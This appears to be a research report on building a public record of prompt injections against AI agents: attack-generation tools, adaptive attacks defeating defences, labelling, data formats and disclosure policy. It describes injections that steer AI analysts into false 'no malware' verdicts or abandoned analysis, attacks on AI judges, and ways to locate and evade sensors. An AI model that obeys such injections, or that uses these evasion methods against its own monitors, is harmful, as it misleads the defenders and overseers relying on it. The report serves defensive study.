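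| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, by reward | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, by example | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, by reward | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, by example | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows and the stronger one in the other, but the evidence is less conclusive than this count suggests. Only the first row has a large gap, between 11 and 19 tasks, and the others differ by one or two. Even the large gap could be luck. If both copies were equally weak and the tasks were independent, a gap of at least eight would appear roughly one time in twelve.

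The 40 tasks were also already known to be vulnerable, so the results don't apply to tasks in general. After training by example, Llama-8B finished only about 15% to 16% of ordinary tasks with either older tool's attacks, down from 40%. An agent that finishes so few tasks may be hard to hijack partly because it does so little.

The researchers attribute this to the tools repeating themselves. Once a tool found a trick that worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished, it could keep earning rewards by reusing it on new tasks. Both tools encouraged variety, but in ways that depended on wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could meet this requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on the results might see thousands of versions of a few tricks and remain vulnerable to all the others.

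PIPETTE rewards new techniques instead. A language model describes how each successful attack works, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software breaks these descriptions down into 32 basic techniques. Another language model then judges how fully those techniques explain each new attack, giving a score *E* between 0 and 1. The tool's bonus for the attack is

bonus = *s* × (1 − *E*),

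where *s* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. A successful rewording of a known trick with *E* = 0.9 earns 0.1, and a successful new trick with *E* = 0.2 earns 0.8. The software updates the techniques every 25 rounds, so a new trick soon stops earning much.

He and colleagues used the same score to measure how well each collection's techniques explained attacks from an unrelated source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off early at about 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or drifted down. PIPETTE's later rose to about 0.6. This fits their account, but they have not checked the language model's scores against human judgement, and they do not claim that repetition is the only cause. The tools also differed in other ways, such as RL-Hammer making twice as many attempts per training round as PISmith.

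PIPETTE's collection was the largest in the study, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and gave the best defence in every row, so the study does not show that large collections are harmful. But the number of attacks was a poor guide to their value. A public record should therefore report how many techniques it contains as well as how many entries.

That will be difficult without an agreed list of techniques. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another attack tool that aims for variety, notes that existing lists have overlapping categories, so two people could sort the same attacks and get different totals. It also reports that Google's testing of Gemini 4 rewarded new techniques, but that Google did not publish its categories or how many of them the attacks covered.

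### Why public tests lose value

Once a test is public, developers can train on it, either deliberately or because it ended up in a large collection of training text. The clearest example so far is PIGuard, the detector that did far better on a test set it had partly trained on than on another.

Whole models have shown similar gaps on newer attacks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, followed less than 5% of them on older public tests but 32% when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from LLMail-Inject. For GPT-5, the figures were at most 0.2% on older tests of agents and 22.8% on the replayed attacks. The contest's attacks may simply be better, so these results don't prove that the models had learned the old tests. Either way, a developer who looked only at the older scores would have greatly underestimated how often the contest's attacks succeed.

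A test can also become outdated when attackers change their methods. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, against most of which almost no attacks had succeeded in the original evaluations. Its attacks used the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

One of the defences marks outside text, and another repeats the user's request after it. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. PIGuard did better than the other detectors but still let 71% of attacks through. The attackers had advantages that a web page's author would lack, such as seeing a detector's confidence score for each attempt. They also had plenty of computing power, because the researchers wanted to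 know whether the defences could be broken, regardless of how much computing it took.

Attacks described as "adaptive" vary widely in effort. Nasr and colleagues broke Meta SecAlign in 96% of cases. When He and colleagues attacked a version of it built on Llama-8B, their stronger adaptive method succeeded on only 5 of 40 tasks. They used small models to write the attacks and allowed about 250 tries per task, and the method succeeded on only 7 tasks even against the unprotected Llama-8B. Their own defence also resisted this method well, but they acknowledge that attackers with a larger budget might do better. A claim that a defence survived adaptive attacks means little without the number of attempts and the strength of the attacker.

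People may also find attacks that automated tools miss. Nasr and colleagues tested an automated search and human contestants on the same selection of scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while the contestants collectively succeeded on all of them. That comparison is from 2025, and attack tools have improved since.

LLMail-Inject recorded this kind of adaptation as it happened. After the first phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. The original text classifier caught 60% of the first phase's working attacks but only 42.5% of the second's. An updated version fell from 68% to 49%. Some other detectors did better on the second phase, so the new attacks were not harder for every kind of defence to catch. With all the improved defences combined, nobody managed a complete attack on the stronger of the contest's two models. Replaying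 the first phase's attacks could not have measured either change.

A few newer projects try to keep their tests current. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared platform for testing defences because many that had looked effective later proved to have limited robustness. Gray Swan has repeated its Arena with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, and describes a new three-week contest against agents as companies deploy them. Fresh rounds prevent memorisation but make progress harder to track, because a lower attack success rate may mean better agents, harder scenarios or weaker contestants. Organisers could tell these explanations apart by including the same old model in every round.

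An old public test still has some use, because an agent that obeys attacks that have been public for years is clearly weak. But a good score doesn't show that an agent is strong, which is one reason for evaluators to keep some attacks private.

Publishing techniques instead of exact attacks doesn't fully prevent misuse either. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a language model sort the successful attacks from the second phase into 12 types, then write 500 new attacks based on descriptions of those types. Without refinement, 90 of the 500 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on the stronger GPT-5.2. Evaluators could use this method to update a test, but attackers could also use it to produce new attacks.

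### Community databases

Volunteers and small projects also collect prompt injections, often by combining what others have published. Thornton's *Prompt Injection Attack Database* offers a free package on PyPI, the main download site for Python software. The collection began with more than 3,900 prompts from 20 sources, including a large set of jailbreaks from Discord and Reddit, players' attempts from Gandalf and 120 handmade attacks. Filtering left about 1,300.

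The filter scores each prompt against more than 60 text patterns typical of attacks. This removes a lot of irrelevant material with little computation, but it favours attacks that look like known ones. An ordinary-sounding work email of the kind that won prizes in LLMail-Inject could easily score badly. The package removes only exact duplicates, so two prompts that differ by a single comma count as separate entries.

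Thornton calls the result "real-world attack techniques". Many of the prompts are real in that people wrote them to use on a chatbot, but this doesn't show that anyone planted them where an agent would read them. The database has fields for recording which models resisted each prompt, and these would be valuable if people filled them in. In May 2026, automatic testing was still a planned feature, and the package was at version 0.1.0.

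Botsters gathers its own observations from a forum it runs, which is meant to be safe for AI agents to read. It checks every post with text patterns and a small language model. If either flags a post, the project's public "observatory" records a cleaned-up copy with the time, the category and the detector's confidence. The project also added more than 30 test cases based on earlier attacks.

These details are useful and come from a live site, which most collections can't offer. But Botsters describes no human review, and a forum about AI agents will attract people who discuss injections as well as those who attempt them. On GitHub, where programmers also do both, nearly all the matches in a phrase search were false. A count of the observatory's entries would also have to leave out the test cases that the project added itself.

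Botsters also lets anyone submit text to its detector and see the verdict, so attackers can rewrite an injection until it passes, as malware writers do with VirusTotal. In its announcement, dated early 2026 and signed by an AI agent called FootGun, Botsters admits that the dataset is small and that the scanner has blind spots. It is unclear whether Botsters or Thornton has kept their collection up to date since then, which matters because attacks change within months.

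Combining such collections can make the evidence look stronger than it is. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, reviewed public datasets and found one with 535,000 rows that merged several others. Some of its "harmless" examples were not harmless. Another set of the same size was repackaged data from the HackAPrompt contest, in which many players were only trying to make a model print a phrase announcing that they had beaten it. HiddenLayer has a commercial reason to find free data inadequate, but anyone can check the repackaging. A developer who trained a detector on one of these sets and tested it on another could be testing it on many of the attacks it was trained on.

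## What an entry should contain and who should label it

If a collection stores only texts and labels, users can't tell later which rows are copies or why someone called a text harmless, so they can't repair it. The record should therefore store sensor data separately from people's conclusions about it.

STIX, a format that security companies use to exchange threat information, already makes this separation. In version 2.1 of the standard (OASIS, 2025), the object that describes a web address can't carry a label or a confidence score. An analyst who thinks the address is malicious has to record that judgement in a separate object. If the analyst later changes the verdict, as VirusTotal's scanners often do, the description of the address stays the same.

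### What the sensor saw

For each match in their web scan, Khodayari and colleagues saved the phrase, 1,000 characters of text around it, its position in the server's response and the piece of code that held it. That is usually enough to tell an instruction from a tutorial, but not to rebuild the page and test it on an agent. An observation should therefore also include the server's full response, the text an agent would extract from it and a screenshot.

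An observation also needs the time, the address, the type of sensor and the sensor's settings. To check whether people could see an injection, Khodayari and colleagues opened each page in an automated browser and waited 30 seconds for its scripts to run. That check would have missed a script that added its text after 40 seconds. Unless the record stores the waiting time, a later reader can't tell whether a clean result means the text was absent or the browser stopped waiting too soon.

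### What people concluded

*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) proposes a set of fields for describing an injection. They cover the ordinary-looking document that carries the text, how the text reaches the model, how the attacker hides it, how it interrupts the model's current task, how it bypasses the model's limits or misuses the agent's permissions, what it asks for, and how the results get back to the attacker. A field can be empty. For example, a plain request for a flan recipe doesn't misuse any permissions.

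McHugh also separates what the attacker wants, how the attacker words the injection and what the product does. HiddenLayer similarly revised its classification to separate objectives from techniques, because the same technique can serve many objectives. An entry should have one label each for intent, technique and observed effect.

A case from June 2026 shows how easily a report can present an attack's intended effect as its actual effect. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes Mac malware containing 38 fake system messages, "built to steer" AI tools into abandoning or refusing their analysis. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) describes the malware as causing such tools to misinterpret or abort their work. If intent and effect had separate fields, whoever filled in the effect would have to cite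 a test or leave it blank.

An entry that claims an attack succeeded should list the model and its version, the agent's tools and instructions, the page format and the number of attempts. McHugh recommends giving a range of success rates instead of a yes or no, since the same text can work on one run and fail on the next.

PromptIntel, an online collection of hostile prompts, comes fairly close to this. The security company dogesec published a complete sample entry, a prompt for writing malware, with fields for severity, the model involved and user ratings. The entry has no field for the grade of evidence or for earlier labels. It also lists two different severities, "medium" for the prompt and "high" in the attached detection rule.

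The sample shows how information can change meaning when it moves between systems. Nobody had rated the prompt, so its average score was 0. dogesec's conversion to STIX copies that score into the confidence field, which makes an unrated prompt look like one that people doubted. The sample also lists an "anonymous researcher" in its threat actor field, and the conversion would create a threat actor object for that researcher.

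### The ad-review case as an entry

Here is how the record could describe the scam page aimed at AI advert checkers, using what Unit 42 published.

| Field | Contents | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Place and time | One web page, first reported in December 2025 | When the text went up and when Unit 42 captured it |
| Saved evidence | Screenshots and code excerpts | Whether Unit 42 kept a complete copy |
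| Sensor | Unit 42's telemetry | Which product saw the page |
| Route to the agent | Hidden page text, code attributes, image code, and scripts that add text later | Which of these an advert checker would read |
| Grade of evidence | Found | Whether an advert checker ever opened the page |
| Intent | Get a scam advert approved | Which company's checker it targeted |
| Technique | False claims of prior approval, some encoded, translated or disguised as data | Which versions work, if any |
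| Observed effect | None known | Whether any checker approved the advert |
| Model and settings | No test reported | How often it would work on any model |
| Label history | Unit 42, March 2026: "AI content moderation bypass", high severity | Whether a second person checked the label, and what the site's owner would say |

Unit 42's label belongs under intent, although the word "bypass" sounds like a result. The empty effect field beside it would make readers less likely to mistake it for one.

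The third column also helps researchers plan. To raise the grade of evidence, a researcher would need logs from a company that checks adverts, because further study of the page couldn't show whether a checker had read it.

### Grouping by wording, then by technique

The ad-review page contains 24 injections with much the same request. The grouping rule determines whether they count as one attack or 24.

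The simplest rule is to compare words. Khodayari and colleagues did this to find their templates, grouping texts whose main words overlapped by more than 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One common measure of overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. If two texts have *n* main words each and differ in one, the overlap is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is 0.6 for four words and 0.78 for eight. With a threshold of 0.75, changing "flan" to "soup" would put two versions of a four-word template in separate groups but keep two versions of an eight-word template together. The rule can also group opposites together. Software that discards "not" as a minor word would treat "approve this page" and "do not approve this page" as identical.

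An attacker could exploit either error. Adding different filler words to each copy would make one template look like hundreds. Adding three words to a harmless 20-word cookie notice would give an overlap of 20/23, or 0.87, and the new text would join the harmless group. If reviewers had already cleared that group, the software might clear the new text too. The operators could prevent this by requiring a review of any text that contains words not found in any reviewed text in its group.

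Comparing words also can't match the ad-review page's French text with its Russian text, so the record needs a second step that groups by technique. Khodayari and colleagues used a language model to score how well each template fitted written descriptions of several techniques. They accepted scores above 0.7 and then reviewed all the labels by hand.

Broad techniques make this step nearly useless. For example, "task override" fitted nearly all the injections in the web scan. Techniques can also be too narrow. McHugh treats two attacks as the same if several fields match, including the route in, the type of permission misused, the list of aims and the route out. Even with one aim per attack, the options McHugh lists for those four fields allow 2 × 4 × 6 × 7 = 336 combinations, almost as many as the 363 templates in the web scan. Real attacks would probably use only a few of these, but two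 labellers could easily choose similar but different combinations for the same attack.

The record should therefore keep every observation and store each grouping separately, with the version of the rule that produced it. An evaluator could then recount old attacks under a new rule and avoid mistaking a rule change for a trend.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two people label the same 100 texts.

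| | B: attack | B: not an attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: attack** | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| **A: not an attack** | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 85 texts. Some of that agreement would happen even if they labelled at random, because both of them say "not an attack" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.85, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both would say "attack" by chance in 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of cases and "not an attack" in 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5%, so *p*ₑ is 0.60. Kappa is then 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

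The correction matters most when attacks are rare. Two people labeling 100 texts might agree that one is an attack and 93 are harmless, while each flags three more that the other considers harmless. They would agree 94% of the time, but kappa would be only 0.22, because they agreed on just one of the seven texts that either of them flagged. Kappa also changes with the mix of cases, so the operators should publish the full table of counts along with the score. They should do this separately for each kind of label, since some questions are much easier than others.

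Effect seems to be one of the easier fields to label. In *PISmith* (2026), the paper on one of the attack tools that He and colleagues compared, two people judged whether a model had carried out the injected task in 200 cases, and they agreed on every one. It would be harder to decide whether a publisher's request for random numbers is an attack.

### Keeping disagreement

STIX has an Opinion object for responding to someone else's judgement. According to ServiceNow's *Threat opinions* (2025), it uses a fixed scale of agreement and disagreement that software can convert into numbers. Terry MacDonald, who proposed the object in 2016, wanted newcomers to see which claims had broad support and which were disputed.

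Averaging those numbers would hide disagreement, because one person who strongly agrees and one who strongly disagrees have the same average as two people with no view. Another weakness, which Huey pointed out in 2018, is that the reasons are free text, so nobody can consistently track patterns in them.

A record of injections could give labellers a short list of reasons for disagreeing with a label, such as "the text only quotes an attack", "I saw a different page" or "I define an attack differently". The operators could use the chosen reason to decide what to do next. If labellers saw different pages, the operators should capture the page again. Disagreements over definitions may never be resolved, in which case the entry should show both labels and how many people chose each. This list is an inference from the trouble PhishTank's moderators had with definitions and from Huey's criticism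 of free text.

### Three ways to admit an entry

| Method | Main cost | How an attacker could game it | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open voting | Delay, and volunteers' time | Fake accounts and farmed reputations | Phishing sites on PhishTank |
| Expert review | Paid hours | Flooding the queue, or writing text that sounds like a tutorial | Web pages and GitHub posts |
| Replay on test agents | Computing, and checking the results | Text that stays inactive during tests | Laboratory tests of known injections |

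Expert review is slow but feasible at the scale of past scans. Nakibly and Babo reviewed 5,251 GitHub posts by hand. If two people each spent two minutes on every post, the review would take a combined 350 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work for one person. An attacker could easily add to the reviewers' work by submitting thousands of borderline pages, so the operators should group reports before anyone reads them.

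A replay gives the text to a test agent and records what the agent does. The agent should have fake accounts and no connection to the real internet, so it must work from the saved copy of the page, including its scripts. A program can log each action the agent attempts. A payment request to a fake bank would count as an attempted payment without any money moving.

One failed replay is very weak evidence that a text doesn't work. If a text works 4% of the time, it takes 74 tries to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Testing each of the 363 templates once, on 13 models and in four page formats, would take 18,876 runs. Repeating each test 74 times would take about 1.4 million.

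People couldn't check that many results by hand, though Khodayari and colleagues did check all 5,200 of theirs. PISmith used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, to judge whether attacks succeeded, and it matched the human verdict in 196 of 200 cases. In the other four, it counted a partial or ambiguous result as a success.

The paper reports a false positive rate of at most 2% for the judge, but it divides the four errors by all 200 cases. A false positive rate should count only cases in which the attack failed. If half of them failed, the rate would be 4%. At that rate, if ten of a record's 1,000 replays succeeded, the judge would wrongly add about 40 more, so only a fifth of the reported successes would be real. Where possible, a program should check the agent's actions instead, as in Gray Swan's Arena.

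An injection shouldn't have to succeed in a replay to be admitted, because most injections found on the web rarely work on the models people have tested. Requiring success would exclude publishers' traps, jokes and early versions of attacks that may improve later. McHugh describes malware, found by Check Point in June 2025, that asked AI analysts to report that they had found no malware. The request failed on the models Check Point tried, but McHugh thinks it is worth recording because more polished versions may follow.

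Attackers could also use replays to test their injections for free, as malware writers do with VirusTotal. The operators could reduce this risk by withholding a submitter's results for a few weeks, though honest site owners would have to wait too.

It would probably work best to let anyone report a page, have software capture and group the reports, and have two people label each new template. Replays would then fill in the effect field. Each part resembles something an earlier project did, but the recommendation to combine them is an inference.

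### Text written for the labeller

An AI labeller has to read hostile text, so an attacker can write instructions to it. Check Point found malware containing text that told the model to give a false verdict. The fake messages in macOS.Gaslight are meant to interrupt the analysis, which may be easier, since a model that detects a possible problem may refuse to continue. If the software treated text without a verdict as harmless, the attacker would succeed either way. The software should send the text to a person whenever the labeller refuses, returns an error or doesn't finish its answer.

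*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of AI systems that evaluate text and finds significant weaknesses, some of which arise without an attacker. For example, an AI judge's choice between two texts can depend on which comes first, so an AI labeller that compares a new injection with an old one should do so in both orders.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) measured deliberate attacks on five AI judges. The strongest method, which searched for a wording that worked, succeeded up to 73.8% of the time. Attacks on a judge's standing instructions were much more effective than attacks in the material it was judging. Someone who submits a web page to the record controls only the material, so 73.8% may overstate the danger.

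The study suggests comparing the verdicts of several models, because filters that look for commands can miss attacks disguised as relevant content. How much this helps depends on how the verdicts are combined. Between 50.5% and 62.6% of attacks transferred from one open model to another. If an attack fools one of three such models and independently has that chance of fooling each of the others, it will fool a majority 75% to 86% of the time. It will fool all three only 26% to 39% of the time, though more often if the models share weaknesses. The operators should therefore send a text to a person whenever the models disagree, instead of taking a vote.

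Even text written in good faith can steer an AI labeller. The notice at the top of Unit 42's report tells AI agents not to read the text in its images. A labeller that followed this instruction would skip the screenshots that contain most of the evidence.

TechRadar's *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* reports that, after the Gaslight discovery, researchers advised defenders to treat malware samples as hostile input and isolate the AI systems that read them. In a public record, this would mean using an AI labeller that had no tools or access to other entries and could output only one of a few fixed answers. A manipulated labeller could still give a wrong answer, but it couldn't change anything else.

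### Limits on poisoning

Independent confirmation should mean that two organisations captured the page with their own sensors. Two reports that trace back to the same feed would count as one. An entry should stay in the record even if confirmation fails, since a page may show its injection only to certain agents.

Confirmation also can't show who wrote the text. A shopkeeper could post a real injection in a review on a rival's product page, and every sensor would correctly report that the page contained it. An entry should therefore record whether the site's operator, a contributor or a visitor controls that part of the page, with "unknown" allowed.

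Limits on any one source work best when they restrict its weight in published statistics, not how many of its observations are stored. Suppose one company supplies 600 of 1,000 observations and the operators want no source to have more than 20% of the weight in a statistic. They would count the company's 600 observations as 100, which, plus the 400 from other sources, makes a total of 500. All 600 would stay in the archive. Bursztein recommended a similar limit for spam filters.

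Planted test items are cases with known answers that the operators mix into the queue. If a labeller has to get at least seven of ten planted attacks right, someone who is right 90% of the time will pass about 99% of the time, and someone who calls everything harmless will fail. The items have to come from unpublished material, or labellers could look up the answers. Some should contain text aimed at AI labellers, to catch people who secretly hand the work to a chatbot.

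Planted items are much worse at catching a careful liar. A labeller who answers honestly except when a friend's site appears will pass every test. The best protection is to assign cases at random, so that labellers can't choose which sites to judge. The use of planted items here is an inference from how easy it was to farm a reputation on PhishTank.

### Appeals

Unit 42's report ends with a list of sites under the heading "Indicators of Compromise". A company that loaded the whole list into its firewall would block both the scam advert and an article on web accessibility whose author hid a joke about cabbage in the code.

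A site owner who appeals could be making any of several different claims, and each should change a different part of the entry:

- If the text was never an instruction to an AI system, the entry should lose its status as an injection, and the history should show the mistake.
- If a visitor posted the text, the entry should say so and stop naming the owner as its source.
- If the owner has removed the text, the entry should gain an end date. The old label was right at the time and should stay.
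- If the text is there but the owner disputes its purpose, a second reviewer should decide on the intent label and publish the owner's explanation.

Owners could prove that they control a site by placing a file on it that the operators specify. This wouldn't show that the site is harmless, because scammers control their own sites too. If every appeal removed a site from blocking lists, scammers would appeal at once and gain a few days each time. A fairer rule would pause blocking only when the entry rests on a single source, and give the operators a short deadline to decide other appeals. These rules are inferences, partly from the college website that reportedly stayed on PhishTank for months after its owner had cleaned it.

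### Removing personal data

An agent's log may contain the user's request, private messages, names and passwords. The company that runs the agent should remove these before it sends anything to the record, so that the record can't leak them.

Deleting personal details would damage the evidence. If an injection tells an agent to forward Maria's messages to Tom, the company could replace the names with "person 1" and "person 2" throughout the log, so that a reader could still follow who was meant to receive what. Replacing an email address with a scrambled code offers less protection than it seems to, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can scramble them the same way and look for a match.

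Details the attacker supplied are the hardest to redact well. A payment address in an injection may identify the criminal, or it may belong to someone whose account the criminal has taken over. Attackers know such details are valuable, and the malware in the Gaslight case removes its own access token from its output so that people who capture its logs can't get it. A company that redacts too much would hide the same kind of evidence, so it should label each redaction with the kind of information removed.

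Redaction can also change an injection's effect, because a model may be more likely to follow a message that uses a real colleague's name than one addressed to "person 2". Replays should therefore use invented names, and the entry should include a note that the tested text differs from the original. An AI tool that does the redacting needs the same isolation as an AI labeller, since it reads the same hostile text.

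### Formats that could carry the entries

Several organisations want to use STIX for this instead of inventing a new format. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) proposes extending it to cover prompt injection, and McHugh lists a formal extension as future work. Filigran's *PromptIntel* describes a working connector that already converts PromptIntel's entries into STIX objects.

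| Part of an entry | What STIX offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text | A custom prompt object, as dogesec built | A standard object that all products recognise |
| Repeated observations | A Sighting, with a count and the first and last dates | An agreed rule for what counts as the same injection |
| Disagreement | An Opinion | Structured reasons |
| Grade of evidence | A general confidence score | Separate values for found, delivered and effective |

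OASIS's *Sighting of Observed Data* shows how a Sighting can link to the observations behind it, which suits an entry based on many observations. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* includes tests for sharing sightings, opinions, confidence scores and new versions of objects. It has no test for prompts, so a product could pass every test and still ignore the injected text.

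A single score would not replace the missing evidence grade. Filigran's connector calculates its scores from severity and users' ratings, so a severe attack with weak evidence could score the same as a mild one that many people had confirmed.

Detection rules have a similar problem. To catch reworded prompts, dogesec recommends rules written in NOVA, which combines keywords, similarity of meaning and evaluation by a language model. But the rule in its sample entry requires the word "socket", so it would miss a rewording that avoids that word, however similar its meaning. A rule that relies on a language model may also give different results with different models, so the entry should name the model.

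MITRE ATLAS could supply shared names for the technique field. It already has a category for attempts to avoid detection by AI security software, which would fit text aimed at an AI labeller. ATLAS describes kinds of attack and STIX describes particular cases, so an entry could use a STIX object for the page and an ATLAS name for the technique.

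## Who should see which parts of the record, and when

Defenders would want everything in an entry, including the exact text, the saved page and the test results. Attackers would want much of it too, so the operators have to decide who can see each part and how soon.

### Does publishing the text help attackers?

The case for keeping payloads secret depends on four claims:

1. Attackers don't already have the text.
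2. The text will still work when they read it.
3. It will work on other agents as well.
4. Defenders gain less from it than attackers do.

Attackers can already get most of the text that the web scans found, because it was on public pages. Google saw little sign that attackers were copying published data-theft prompts, but that is only weak evidence that publication is harmless. Older agents often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably even when an injection fooled them, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

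Attackers usually don't know which injections work. In the trials by Khodayari and colleagues, about 98% of runs had no effect, so someone who copied injections at random would mostly copy failures. If the operators published replay results next to each payload, a copier could pick out the few that succeed. For most entries, the effect field is therefore more sensitive than the payload.

A successful payload can keep working for a long time. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest, and on the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks that had worked on a model worked on it again. The whole set succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which no contestant had targeted. This difference exaggerates the improvement, because the organisers had picked some of the attacks for beating Gemini 2.5 Pro. Waiting a few weeks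 before publishing would not make such payloads harmless unless somebody used the time to build a defence.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that successful attacks often worked on other agents too. In the later contest, attacks that had beaten the strongest model usually worked on weaker ones, but those that had beaten Qwen worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Claude Opus 4.5. Publishing an attack on a weak agent therefore mostly endangers people who use other weak agents. The 95 attacks that the organisers published had failed on every closed model, but that test does not protect people who run open models.

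How much the record helps defenders compared with attackers depends on the defender. Khodayari and colleagues suggest blocking the few dozen templates that account for most injections, which would be easy but would mainly stop texts that rarely work. A company with millions of agent logs would learn little from those texts, but two people building a shopping agent may never have seen a live injection and would learn a lot.

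There is strong reason to keep a payload secret if it is new or private, works reliably and transfers to other agents, but very little reason to hide a request to repeat one string forever when that request is already on a thousand servers.

### What secrecy costs

The argument against secrecy is that it mainly keeps small defenders and outside evaluators uninformed. The attacker who wrote an injection already has it, and large companies can see attacks in their own logs. Independent developers don't have such logs, and they could download only the weak attacks from the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues.

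Outside evaluators also need the evidence so they can check other people's claims. If only the operators could see the pages behind a label, nobody else could test the operators' totals or discover that half of the "attacks" were publishers' traps.

Small developers don't always need the payload, though. They could use a hosted test to find out whether an agent is vulnerable without seeing it. Blocking attacks is harder to support this way, because a detection rule usually reveals the payload it matches, and a public service that checks pages on request would let attackers test their drafts, as malware writers do on VirusTotal. Giving small developers an affordable route to vetted access would be better than publishing every rule or withholding them all.

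### How published observations reveal sensors

Even reports without payloads can help attackers. Bethencourt, Franklin and Vernon (2005) showed in *Mapping Internet Sensors With Probe Response Attacks* how public attack reports can reveal the sensors behind them. Their main example was the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collected firewall logs covering 687,340 internet addresses. It kept the addresses secret but published how many suspicious connections its sensors had recorded on each port, a numbered channel on a computer.

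Suppose an attacker knows that one of 1,000 addresses is a sensor, and has ten ports that hardly anyone uses.

1. The attacker divides the addresses into ten groups of 100 and probes each group on a different port.
2. About two hours later, the public report shows activity on one port, which identifies the group that contains the sensor.
3. The attacker divides that group into ten groups of ten, and then the right one of those into single addresses.

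Three rounds take about six hours, whereas testing the addresses one at a time could take months. Other people's traffic might confuse the result, so on a port that normally gets fewer than five reports, the attacker sends each address five packets instead of one.

In simulations covering the whole internet, an attacker with the bandwidth of about 2,500 hijacked home connections found every sensor in just under three days, and one with the bandwidth of about a dozen needed 34 days. *Defending Against Probe-Response Attacks* puts the time at less than a day with faster scanning tools and better marks. An attacker who knows where the sensors are can avoid them or flood them with false data. Bethencourt and colleagues consider the damage essentially permanent, because organisations can't easily change their addresses.

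With prompt injections, an attacker might need only one round to find the sensors. The attacker could put a different mark, such as an invented product name, in each page or email and watch the record for those marks. A web server can even give every visitor a different mark. If the operators published one, the attacker could use the server's log to identify which visitor was the sensor and serve it clean pages from then on. Published marks from emails would reveal which companies' agents report to the record.

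*Security Against Probe-Response Attacks in Collaborative Intrusion Detection* (Shmatikov and Wang, 2007) points out that probes can also reveal what a detector catches. Someone who planted 50 differently worded injections could learn from the published entries which wordings the sensors had recognised.

Removing obvious marks, such as numbers and random strings, helps only a little, because ordinary words can carry a mark too. An attacker who chooses between two synonyms at ten places in a text can make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 distinguishable versions.

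Researchers have examined several countermeasures for network sensors. The last column of the table is an inference about injections.

| Countermeasure | Effect on network sensors | Problem for injections |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports only with trusted members | Stops outsiders from finding the sensors | The public loses the reports |
| Publish only the most common items | Makes the search too slow to be practical | Hides new and targeted attacks |
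| Discard four-fifths of reports at random | Attacker needs about 20 probes per address to have only a 1% chance of missing a sensor | Planting more marked pages costs almost nothing |
| Delay publication | Slows a search that takes several rounds | Unique marks need only one round |
| Hash the details (replace them with scrambled codes) | Attacker can hash the known marks and look for matches | The same |
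| Shuffle details between reports | Hides nearly all sensors in a simulation | Separates each injection from its page |

Vasilomanolakis and colleagues propose shuffling, which reduced the number of sensors found from 500,000 to about 100 and kept overall totals correct. But it depends on noticing the attack first, and an evaluator who needs to see an injection on its original page could not use shuffled entries. An earlier method that discarded more reports as an attack intensified still exposed 31% of the sensors and left the public without 62% of the reports.

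Shmatikov and Wang identify a trade-off that no format removes. Members need to hear quickly about attacks that many sensors see, but a report that only one sensor could have produced exposes that sensor. Hiding rare reports protects sensors but also hides targeted attacks and the early stages of new ones.

Restricting access to members doesn't fully solve this, because an attacker may control some of them. If each member has an independent probability *p* of seeing a report and the attacker controls *A* members, the attacker sees it with probability

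1 − (1 − *p*)^*A*.

With *p* = 1% and *A* = 50, that is about 39%. The operators should therefore send a rare injection only to people who can act on it. They could publish its exact wording once independent organisations have found it on unrelated sites. Until then, they could describe it only in broad terms, in a monthly batch without exact dates.

### When agents read the record

Many people now read websites through AI agents, so a page of collected injections could hijack some of the agents that read it. Unit 42 put a notice at the top of its report telling AI agents to treat the content as educational, not to follow the commands in it and not to open the malicious links. Unit 42 also advised people against giving the page to an agent.

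The notice is itself an instruction to AI systems on a web page. An agent that ignores all such instructions doesn't need it, and an agent that obeys them all may go on to obey the injections further down. The notice can help only agents between these extremes, such as those that treat it as information about the page's contents. An agent that retrieves only the paragraph relevant to a user's question may never receive the notice. Khodayari and colleagues also saw a few models identify an injection and obey it anyway, so an agent may understand the warning and still follow the injections.

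Researchers could easily test how much the notice helps. They could replace the report's commands with harmless ones, give many agents the page with and without the notice, and count how often the agents obeyed in each case.

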